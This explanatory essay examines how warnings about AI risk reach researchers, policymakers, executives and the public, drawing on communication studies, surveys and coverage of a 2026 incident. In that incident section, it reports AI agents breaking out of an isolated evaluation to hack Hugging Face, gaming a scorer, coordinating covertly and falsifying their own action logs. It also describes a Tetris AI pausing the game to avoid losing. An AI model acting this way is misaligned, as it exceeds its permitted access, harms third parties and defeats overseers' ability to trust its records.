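# Messages about AI risk: what researchers, policymakers and business leaders are told, and who hears public figures' warnings

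## What does it mean for a warning to reach an audience?

For more than a decade, scientists, company heads and campaigners have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale. Some warnings concern misuse, such as a person or state using an AI system to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Others concern loss of control, where a system pursues aims its developers never intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The worst outcome of either would be human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warned about in a one-sentence statement in May 2023. The most severe dangers are usually called existential risks, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of these harms are.

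Most people cannot check claims about AI risk for themselves, so they depend on a messenger, the person or body that delivers the warning. The warning's effect then depends on who hears it and what they can do about it.

### Four audiences, five outcomes

Machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, choose what to work on, which results to publish and whom to work for. Policymakers write laws, set budgets and hold hearings, though much of what a legislator learns about a technical subject comes through staff, who choose which memos and visitors reach the legislator. Business leaders mostly decide whether to buy AI products and on what conditions. A few of them run frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and decide whether to train and release the next model. The general public decides very little directly,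 but it votes, chooses what to buy, writes to representatives and occasionally marches. The other audiences watch it for signs of what they will be held accountable for.

When someone claims that a warning "worked", they could mean any of these:

1. People noticed it. The share of an audience that noticed a warning at all is its reach.
2. People believed it. The persuasion effect is the change in belief or policy support that a message causes in those who receive it, measured against a comparison group.
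3. People came to rank the issue higher among the problems that matter to them, which researchers call salience.
4. People became willing to act, for example by writing to a representative or joining a protest. This is mobilisation, and surveys usually record the willingness and not the letter.
5. A government or a company changed its policy.

A warning can change people's beliefs, the salience of an issue, or policy without changing the other two. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still consider it less pressing than rent and hospital waiting times. Salience can rise when people start arguing about a risk they had ignored, even if their beliefs stay the same. Policy can change without any shift in public beliefs or attention if a warning convinces one person who drafts bills for a committee.

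The average change in belief across all adults does not separate how many people noticed a warning from how much it changed their beliefs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 40% of adults notice a famous scientist's warning and raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by an average of 2 percentage points. The other 60% never hear of it, and their estimates stay the same. The average across all adults then rises by 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 points. A warning that reached only 8% of adults but raised their estimates by an average of 10 points would produce the same 0.8-point rise.

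A shift of 0.8 points is also hard to detect. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points (again an invented figure), the difference between the averages of two separate polls of 1,000 adults, one before the warning and one after, has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the shift itself. So whether the polls show no change or a small rise, they are weak evidence of whether the warning worked.

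### Source credibility

Communication researchers were studying why messages don't always change minds long before AI risk became a common concern. One of their oldest ideas is source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a messenger to be. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an early test of the role of trustworthiness, conducted with a history class at Yale.

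The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later they read a booklet of four short articles on topics then in the news, each with a source named at the end. Hovland and Weiss varied the sources but not the text. Some students saw an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine credited to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class rated trustworthy. Others saw it credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3% rated trustworthy.

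Right after the reading, opinion had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one ("net" subtracts the students who moved the other way). For the submarine article, the figures were 36.0% and zero. On the future of cinemas, though, a gossip columnist moved slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine. Students learned the facts about equally well whichever name was on the article. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people can take in an argument from a source they distrust but are unwilling to accept it.

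Four weeks later the gap had closed, with a net change of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. The late gain for distrusted sources is an instance of the "sleeper effect", a term from earlier research on American Army films. Hovland and Weiss attribute this to people remembering the content but no longer spontaneously connecting it with whoever said it.

Hovland and Weiss's results predict that a famous person's warning about AI will produce a larger immediate shift among people who trust that person, and that the difference between messengers will be much smaller a month later. The second prediction may not hold for well-known AI critics. Hovland and Weiss picked sources who could plausibly have argued either side, and they expected no sleeper effect where people associate a communicator and a position so closely that thinking of one brings up the other. A scientist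 or executive known for warning about AI fits that description rather well, so listeners who distrust that person may go on discounting the message.

The study is also weak evidence for any precise claim. Its main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. There was no unsigned article for comparison, so the whole gap could come from students rejecting *Pravda* and none of it from respect for Oppenheimer. That difference matters a good deal to anyone choosing a spokesperson. The students were also, as Hovland and Weiss put it, a "captive audience". They were given the article and asked to read it through, which is not how most people encounter a warning about AI.

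### The two-step flow

The two-step flow hypothesis describes how a message gets to people who were not paying attention. It holds that ideas tend to pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow the news less. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (Katz, 1957) reviews the evidence for this hypothesis, which came out of a study of the 1940 American presidential election.

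The term "opinion leader" is misleading, because here it means someone like a well-informed neighbour. Shah and Scheufele (2006), in *Explicating Opinion Leadership*, quote Katz's view that such people are found at every level of society and are "very much like the people they influence".

Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955) studied how the idea worked in shopping, fashion, public affairs and cinema-going in Decatur, Illinois. Kollár's *Decatur* (2015) reports that the publisher of *True Story*, a magazine for working-class women, paid $20,000 for the study. The idea appealed because readers who advised their friends would multiply the effect of an advertisement. Interviewers questioned 718 women over 16 in several rounds during 1945. A woman counted as an opinion leader on a subject if she said in two interviews that others had recently asked her advice on it, or if she said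 so once and also thought she was more sought after than other women.

In shopping, about half the women had recently switched to a new product or brand, and personal influence played a part in roughly a third of those switches. The researchers could compare the social status of 66 advisers with that of their followers, and two-thirds of these advisers were on the same level as their followers. Married women under 45 with two or more children were the most likely to be advisers (38%, against 16 to 23% in the other groups), which Katz and Lazarsfeld attributed to daily practice at running a household. So the women tended to be influenced by people with relevant experience and similar budgets.

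If warnings about AI travel the same way, a famous scientist on television mainly supplies the message, and a cousin who works in software or a colleague who reads technology news does the persuading. What they say may differ from what the scientist said. The earlier arithmetic then needs another term, because people who never noticed the warning can still change their views. If a quarter of the 60% who missed it hear about it from a friend and shift by 1 point, that adds 0.6 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.15, and the population average rises by 0.95 instead of 0.8. If the friend is dismissive, the extra term is negative.

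It is unclear how far the Decatur findings apply to warnings about AI. A woman could test advice about soap by trying the soap, but nobody can test a claim about extinction that way, and it seems as likely that people would rely on distant experts as on friends. *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (Katz, 2015) discusses an old exception in which the influence came from a distant figure. During the Second World War, millions of Americans treated the radio singer Kate Smith as a kind of mother figure, and she urged them to buy war bonds. Later researchers call such a person a "parasocial" leader, one with whom followers have a trusting, one-sided relationship through the media. A celebrity who warns about AI might persuade fans directly in this way, without a neighbour passing the message on. Katz also cites a 2006 proposal that media are now tailored so closely to each person that the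 second step is unnecessary, though he expects people to need more interpreters, and more specialised ones. He has come to think that researchers would do better to ask who talks to whom about what than to look for leaders.

### Agenda-setting

Both ideas so far concern whether people accept a message. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, asked instead which issues people think are worth having an opinion about. They quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

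During the 1968 presidential campaign, researchers interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate. They asked each voter to name the main issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's campaign information. The emphasis that the media gave each issue in their most prominent stories correlated almost perfectly with the emphasis that voters gave it, at 0.967, where 1 would be an exact match. For minor stories, the correlation was 0.979. Voters who leaned towards one candidate generally tracked the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own side.

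On this account, a famous person's warning makes AI more salient to the public if editors give it space and keep returning to the subject. The account doesn't predict whether people will believe the warning. A column ridiculing it would raise the salience of AI about as much as one endorsing it, because the effect depends on the total amount of coverage. One interview, however striking, adds little to that total. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field later widened from which issues people have in mind to which features of an issue, which brought it close to the study of framing. By that extension, coverage that keeps describing AI as a threat to jobs should lead people to think of it as a jobs issue, even if the public figure was talking about extinction.

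McCombs and Shaw say that their correlations do not prove that the media set the agenda, since voters and editors may have been reacting separately to the same events. They found this implausible because hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign except through the news. That reply is much weaker for AI, because many people use chatbots at work or have watched their children do homework with one, and could become concerned without any news coverage. The correlations also compare the town as a whole with the media as a whole, across a handful of issues, so they do not show whether any story influenced any individual voter.

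### Why an experiment can show cause and a later poll cannot

Suppose a pollster asks people, a week after a televised warning about AI, whether they saw it and how worried they are, and finds that those who saw it worry more. The warning may have worried them, but worried people also seek out programmes about AI and remember them better. Comparing this week's poll with last month's avoids that problem, but other news during the month, such as a layoff, a film or a hacking incident, could also have changed people's answers. Interviewing the same people twice shows who changed, but not whether the warning or something else in between caused the change.

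Earlier researchers had found that soldiers who thought an Army film was propaganda changed their opinions less than soldiers who thought it was informative. Distrust of the film might have weakened its effect, or the distrustful soldiers might have been people no film would persuade. Hovland and Weiss designed their Yale study to address this problem. Each student read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones, so a generally suspicious student affected the results for both kinds of source.

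A survey experiment deals with the problem more thoroughly. Researchers randomly assign people to read either the warning or something unrelated, such as an article about gardening, and compare their answers. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups about equally anxious, educated and fond of technology news before they start. If the group that read the warning then gives higher estimates of the risk, by more than chance would explain, the warning is the cause.

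The experiment does not measure reach. Everyone in the first group receives the message, so the result corresponds to the 2 points in the invented example, not the 40%. A poll can estimate the 40%, within the limits of people's memory. Multiplying the two gives a fair guess at the effect on a whole population only if the effect lasts and people who come across a warning by themselves respond as they would if a researcher showed it to them. At Yale, about half of the effect of a trusted name had disappeared within four weeks.

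## Why is the same risk described differently to different audiences?

In spring 2022, the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that the risk from AI is real and important. An entry could be a paragraph or a "one-liner" of at most 25 words, and it had to suit at least one of three audiences: policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The organisers doubted that one text could easily suit all three. They told entrants that policymakers might not know about recent advances or have the training to follow the details, and might care more about AI's effects on society. They expected executives to know the latest technology but not how it works internally, and to be thinking about which projects to fund and whom to hire. They expected researchers to know the technology well, and thought some might already have heard about existential risk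 and carried on as before.

An AI system trained to collect a reward can find ways of collecting it that its designers never wanted, and several entrants chose this problem. One told policymakers about an AI that had learned to play Tetris. The game sped up until winning was impossible, and the AI paused it just before the last piece fell to avoid losing. An entrant writing for researchers made the same point in one sentence: the designers' implicit goal is for the system to get good at the game, while the explicit goal in the program is to rack up points by any means. A legislator can easily retell the Tetris story, but a researcher can apply the duller sentence about goals to whatever system they are training. A one-liner for policymakers and executives leaves out the mechanism: you wouldn't hire an employee without references, so why make an AI that doesn't share your values? This is easy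 to remember but slightly wrong, because the worry is mostly that developers will build such a system without realising it.

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety released roughly the best 80 of more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers had helped to select them, and the Center's staff had then reviewed and fact-checked them, but the Center did not have enough data to rank them. The organisers had said they would test the arguments on each audience, but they reported no such tests when they announced the results. The collection therefore shows what people who presumably already took AI risk seriously expected others to find convincing.

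### What a writer needs to know about the reader

Writers usually explain technical ideas by comparing them with something the reader already understands. One entrant told policymakers that controlling a very advanced AI would be like drafting a law to constrain Google or China, which have the resources to get around it. A neighbouring entry, mainly for researchers, described companies and states like these as "strong optimizers" held in check by poor coordination and limited foresight, and warned that AI could remove those limits. The two arguments are nearly the same, but the policymakers' version could mislead readers into thinking that a bigger fine would be enough to control an AI, because a company has an address and directors, and a court can fine it.

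How much time an audience has matters as much as its training. A one-liner has room for a conclusion but seldom for the reasons or doubts. One entrant wrote that most AI experts think advanced AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. Another participant doubted this. The entrant had taken the claim from a journalist's article and could not tell what she had based "most" on. The journalist's sentence was also submitted as a one-liner for policymakers, under her name but without the doubt. A researcher might have looked it up, but a busy legislator could easily have repeated it in a hearing.

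Entrants also asked their readers for different things. One who wanted policymakers to regulate AI compared it with toxic chemicals, which companies cannot use without oversight. Another begged executives not to fund the initiative that might turn everyone into paperclips, an allusion to a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at any cost. An entry for executives and researchers pointed out that theorists have a formal description of an ideally intelligent agent but nothing comparable for human values, and urged its readers to start work on the problem. These requests would be little use to readers who could not act on them, such as a researcher asked to bring in chemical-style oversight or a senator asked to formalise human values. Communication researchers use the term "frame" for the aspect of a risk that a message puts first, and the most suitable frame often depends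 on which decision the reader controls.

Readers also start from different beliefs. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The scenarios ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. The two groups were close on medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, and further apart on AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

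If the same pattern holds for warnings, much of the public already expects trouble, and a message to them has to explain which trouble and what anyone can do about it. An expert may accept every danger on the list and still think the technology worthwhile. But this is a rough guide. The 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, so a scenario received about 25 expert ratings on average, and the gap on any single one is uncertain. Most of the scenarios have nothing to do with extinction. Experts also disagree among themselves, and Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which a third of AI experts considered the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, bad or extremely bad.

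The research that Brauner and colleagues review gives little reason to expect that explaining more would close the gap. In a study of nanotechnology, experts and laypeople differed in their values as well as in what they knew. In another study, people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, while other studies link familiarity with AI to greater trust. A writer who assumes that sceptics or worried people simply lack information will often be wrong.

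Finally, audiences accept different things as evidence. One entry for policymakers relied on a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton's name would be less persuasive to a researcher, who would rather see data and can think of equally distinguished colleagues who disagree with him.

### One incident in several versions

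The competition entries were written by volunteers for imaginary readers. In July 2026 a real event gave many people something to explain.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, using software tools and taking long series of steps on their own. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

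The account closest to a research paper is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three investigators at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. It begins with what the agents did together. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators then describe the limits of their work at length. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the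 analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

These priorities make sense for a reader who studies how AI systems behave, since motives and coordination may carry over to other models. But OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were outside the agreed scope, so a legislator who wanted to know whether the company had been careless would find most of that question unanswered.

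The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, August 26, covers more of it, though not at the start. The introduction describes routine testing and calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks. It says that OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected and that the model mainly responsible was a prototype the company never meant to release. The next chapter opens by explaining that OpenAI runs such evaluations to make its models safer. In the introduction, OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early warning signs could have triggered an earlier response, but the report identifies one of them only in a later chapter. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

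Reporters reversed the order. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its information from OpenAI's report but led with the company's failure to act on several warning signs. Both versions are accurate, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would probably form quite different opinions of OpenAI from each.

Some early coverage was simpler than the facts turned out to be. In late July, Fortune (2026) told general readers that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own analysis broadly agreed, saying that the agent had not been trying to break things. A month later, Wijk and colleagues described agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.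 Anyone who had read only the July article would have missed this more worrying finding. Fortune had less evidence to work with, but its explanation was also a better story, and corrections rarely reach as many readers.

Reports for company security teams described the incident as a break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* led with who was responsible, noted that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and raised questions of liability and disclosure. Hugging Face titled its own technical timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), which uses the security term "intrusion" and indicates where the intruder came from. Willison also recorded a statement to Reuters from the technology chief of Modal, whose service the agent had used along the way. He said that a customer had left an access point open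 to anyone and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. This is more useful to a customer deciding whether to change passwords than information about the agents' motives.

OpenAI's report gives its lessons for the two kinds of specialist in separate chapters. The chapter on security warns that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents and calls for safeguards that do not depend on one another. The chapter on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, covers the habit of gaming tests and how persistence can make bad behaviour worse. Both chapters describe the same agents, but the security chapter presents them as a model for future attackers and the alignment chapter as a product of flawed training. A company that buys AI products can act on the advice about safeguards, but only a developer can change the training.

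Lawmakers mostly asked what the companies knew and when. In a letter to OpenAI, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its tests. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), lawmakers asked OpenAI to publish its logs and to explain when it had learned of the incident, whether Hugging Face had noticed first, and when the two companies had spoken. OpenAI's August report answers much of this. The compromise of Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident.

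The report did not satisfy Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. In early September he wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Deccan Chronicle, Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" and called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he wanted answers to 16 questions by October 1. CyberScoop quoted him as saying the investigation would cover the hacking "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in the same week. Blumenthal (2026) first raised the agents' efforts to evade safeguards and monitoring, which he thought more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed, and then reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

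Neither senator needed the finding about the scorer to make his case, because a company can be reckless whether its agents were trying to get the answers or the marking scheme. Hawley himself connected the incident to extinction, which appears neither in OpenAI's introduction nor among the investigators' main findings. Whether that connection is fair depends on how much we can infer about a far more capable system from one that breaks rules to pass a test today. The incident is some evidence on that question, but a senator's letter has little room to weigh it.

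### Objections to tailoring

When the Center for AI Safety announced its competition on an online forum, one reader complained that it was paying for persuasive arguments on only one side, whether or not they were true, and was asking for one-liners. The forum's moderators took the announcement off the front page because their rules favour explaining over persuading.

The complaint has force. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a good campaigner can find a gripping line for 90% of true warnings and 90% of false ones. Hearing a gripping line then gives a listener no information about whether the warning is true. Now suppose that fact-checkers reject 10% of the lines for true warnings and 70% of those for false ones. Lines survive for 81% of true warnings and 27% of false ones, so a true warning is three times as likely as a false one to reach the listener with a gripping line. The organisers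 forbade misleading arguments and judged entries on soundness as well as effect, which answers part of the complaint. But while fact-checkers can find out whether an AI really paused a game of Tetris, they cannot look up whether a future system will escape human control, so they are much less able to separate true warnings from false ones when the claims are of that kind.

Some of the competition's defenders replied that other movements write slogans too, and that if the danger is as great as they believe, persuasion is worth some loss of purity. That explains why people write slogans, but it gives listeners no more reason to trust what the slogans say. A more useful suggestion was to pay for the best arguments on both sides, so that sceptics could see the strongest cases for and against the risk together. Someone objected that the two sets of slogans might cancel out. They might, though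 a strong case for worrying about AI should survive the comparison. The original critic made a more modest proposal to ask for fast, memorable explanations instead of persuasion. An explanation can succeed by leaving readers better informed, even if they remain unconvinced.

A message written for one audience may also reach others, so writers should assume that every audience will see every version. One entrant who wrote for politicians added, on a public page that any politician could read, that he used stories because the politicians he knew had no interest in complicated facts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's technical report became general news on the day it appeared and the subject of a Senate inquiry within two weeks.

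Overhearing a message meant for another audience does little harm when the two versions differ only in emphasis. A senator who reads the investigators' report finds more about the agents and less about OpenAI's management, but nothing that contradicts what other people told the Senate. A difference in tone is more awkward. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. The official report's opening is measured and conveys none of this alarm. A reader of both could conclude that the report hid the investigators' alarm, or that the blog exaggerated it. The investigator did label the post as a personal view, which helps, since people can reasonably expect a joint report to contain only what its authors agree on. Without such labels, readers may distrust the writer, as the Yale students distrusted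 *Pravda*.

The investigators also used a footnote to address the objection that softening a message misleads readers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they edited the draft after OpenAI commented on its structure, emphasis and tone. They explain that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, although Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive claims. Readers cannot tell which sentences were softened, but unlike readers of most softened messages, they know that some may have been and can allow for it.

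Audiences find it harder to allow for a danger that the messenger never mentions. Suppose a campaigner thinks extinction is the main risk but talks to a senator only about hacking, because hacking sounds less strange. Everything the campaigner says may be true, and the senator can check it against what happened in July 2026. If the campaigner then asks for a law that makes companies report such incidents, hacking is reason enough, and the senator loses little by not hearing the rest. But hacking alone hardly justifies a worldwide halt to training more capable models. A senator who supported a halt at the campaigner's request would be backing a drastic measure without knowing the real reason for it, and would have no answer when a colleague asked. Lawmakers also judge how serious a danger is partly by how worried the experts seem, so if enough experts keep quiet about extinction in order to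 sound reasonable, lawmakers will assume the experts aren't worried about it.

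## What persuades machine-learning researchers?

If lawmakers are guided by experts, what worries the experts matters a good deal. At least two studies have recorded how machine-learning researchers react to texts about AI risk. One team asked which texts they liked. A later experimenter tested whether reading such texts changed their minds and found no change clearly greater than chance would produce. The rest of the evidence comes from public disputes and surveys, which show researchers' opinions better than the reasons for them.

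### How researchers received the warnings of 2014–2016

When the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity, some of the people building AI systems were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that the worst case was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). In an interview around the same time, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in several centuries but which nobody could work on productively now.

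Ng had a technical reason for thinking the danger was remote. Translation systems had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a reasonable inference at the time, but an argument based on what current systems cannot do has to be made again whenever the systems improve. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng repeated the Mars comparison the following March, while granting that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to committees on the subject, but said of such a committee, "I don’t want to be on it".

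Splinter's reporter described Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today’s technologies". That objection is about expertise, so it wouldn't apply to a colleague who gave the same warning. Some researchers were already worried. According to the same article, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered a list of sceptical experts with a list of worried ones, restricted to well-cited professors and respected industry scientists, though its author doubted that competing lists described the disagreement very well.

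AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a survey by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016, a scientific society for AI wrote on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work, and asked when we would achieve superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results under a headline claiming that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

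The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about dates. He had treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that anyone who chose a later date saw no threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and Dafoe argued that, by Etzioni's logic, we could ignore climate change too. They added that Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about the threat directly, and that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But "bad" includes outcomes well short of extinction, so this figure is also weaker than it sounds.

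In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. There is no sign that the exchange changed anyone's mind, but it revealed a central disagreement about when to start working on the problem. Ng thought he could do nothing useful about a distant problem, while Dafoe and Russell thought people should start on a hard problem well before it arrives. Researchers could disagree about this even if they agreed on every date in Etzioni's survey.

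Other researchers denied that the problem would ever arise. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* expressed surprise that AI researchers themselves claimed superintelligence was impossible. Only a quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed had made that claim.

Outsiders' warnings affected at least one young researcher. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) recalls that he entered the field excited, and that over the next two years the concerns of economists, philosophers and the mass media "gradually seeped into me". This is one person's account, but such a gradual influence would not show up in an experiment where people read for five minutes and then answer questions.

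### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they contacted. In autumn 2019 they asked how much the researchers trusted organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other technology companies, and Facebook scored lowest among the American ones. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, whereas the American public gave it 1.56.

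These figures suggest, but don't establish, that researchers would find a warning from a scientific society more persuasive than one from a general. Zhang and colleagues asked whom researchers would trust with power over AI, and people can distrust an army's intentions while believing what it tells them about a weapon. The company ratings are also out of date. They were collected in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and OpenAI had announced only that March that it would stop being purely a non-profit.

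Most of these researchers (68%) thought that AI safety, broadly defined, deserved a higher priority, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Yet they gave less importance than the public did to "value alignment", which the survey defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. They already accepted that AI could do harm. Someone who wanted to persuade them about existential risk would have had the harder task of connecting the harms they recognised to the much larger ones they had heard about from Musk and Hawking.

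### Which texts researchers like

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises those interviews and reports that only 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment.

 

Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, then ran a pilot study and published it that December, a few months after the Center for AI Safety's competition. They tested eight introductions to AI safety on randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). About 28 people read or watched each introduction and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

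Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by a machine-learning researcher, came first on all three questions. It was followed overall by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay in which Sam Bowman urged his colleagues in language processing to engage with safety. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment and Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* tied for the next place. The readers tended not to like Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard, and they liked the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI even less. An introductory talk by Paul Christiano also did poorly on how much readers liked it. The table gives each text's place on each question, with a range where Gates and Burns treated several texts as tied.

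| Text by | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

In their comments, readers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and any emphasis on fear or extinction. Gates and Burns noted that people already committed to AI safety think highly of Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so campaigners who share their own favourites may choose badly.

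The pilot doesn't show which text is most persuasive, because nobody measured readers' beliefs before and after reading. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment or extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI is dangerous. Researchers may have preferred his posts for their style, or because the posts didn't argue for anything alarming. A reader could rate Steinhardt's posts a 7 and Carlsmith's text a 3, yet be worried only by Carlsmith's.

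The texts also differed in author, argument, length and format, which makes it hard to tell which of these affected the ratings. Hovland and Weiss had avoided this problem by changing only the source. Finding out whether Cotra's argument or her lack of standing in machine learning put readers off would require showing half of them her essay under a famous researcher's name. The same people read all eight texts in a set order, so an early text could have affected their view of a later one. With 28 readers and a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), each average rating would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the order of neighbouring texts in the ranking would mean little.

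Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, gives similar advice. He recommends explaining instead of trying to convince, taking criticism seriously, and sharing papers that the academic community has already accepted. His advice is based on impressions from those conversations, and he had no comparison group either.

### Whether reading changes their minds

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured beliefs before and after. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Around 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship that funded the study.

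Field first asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aim. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match the results.) The share who had at most heard of the idea was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

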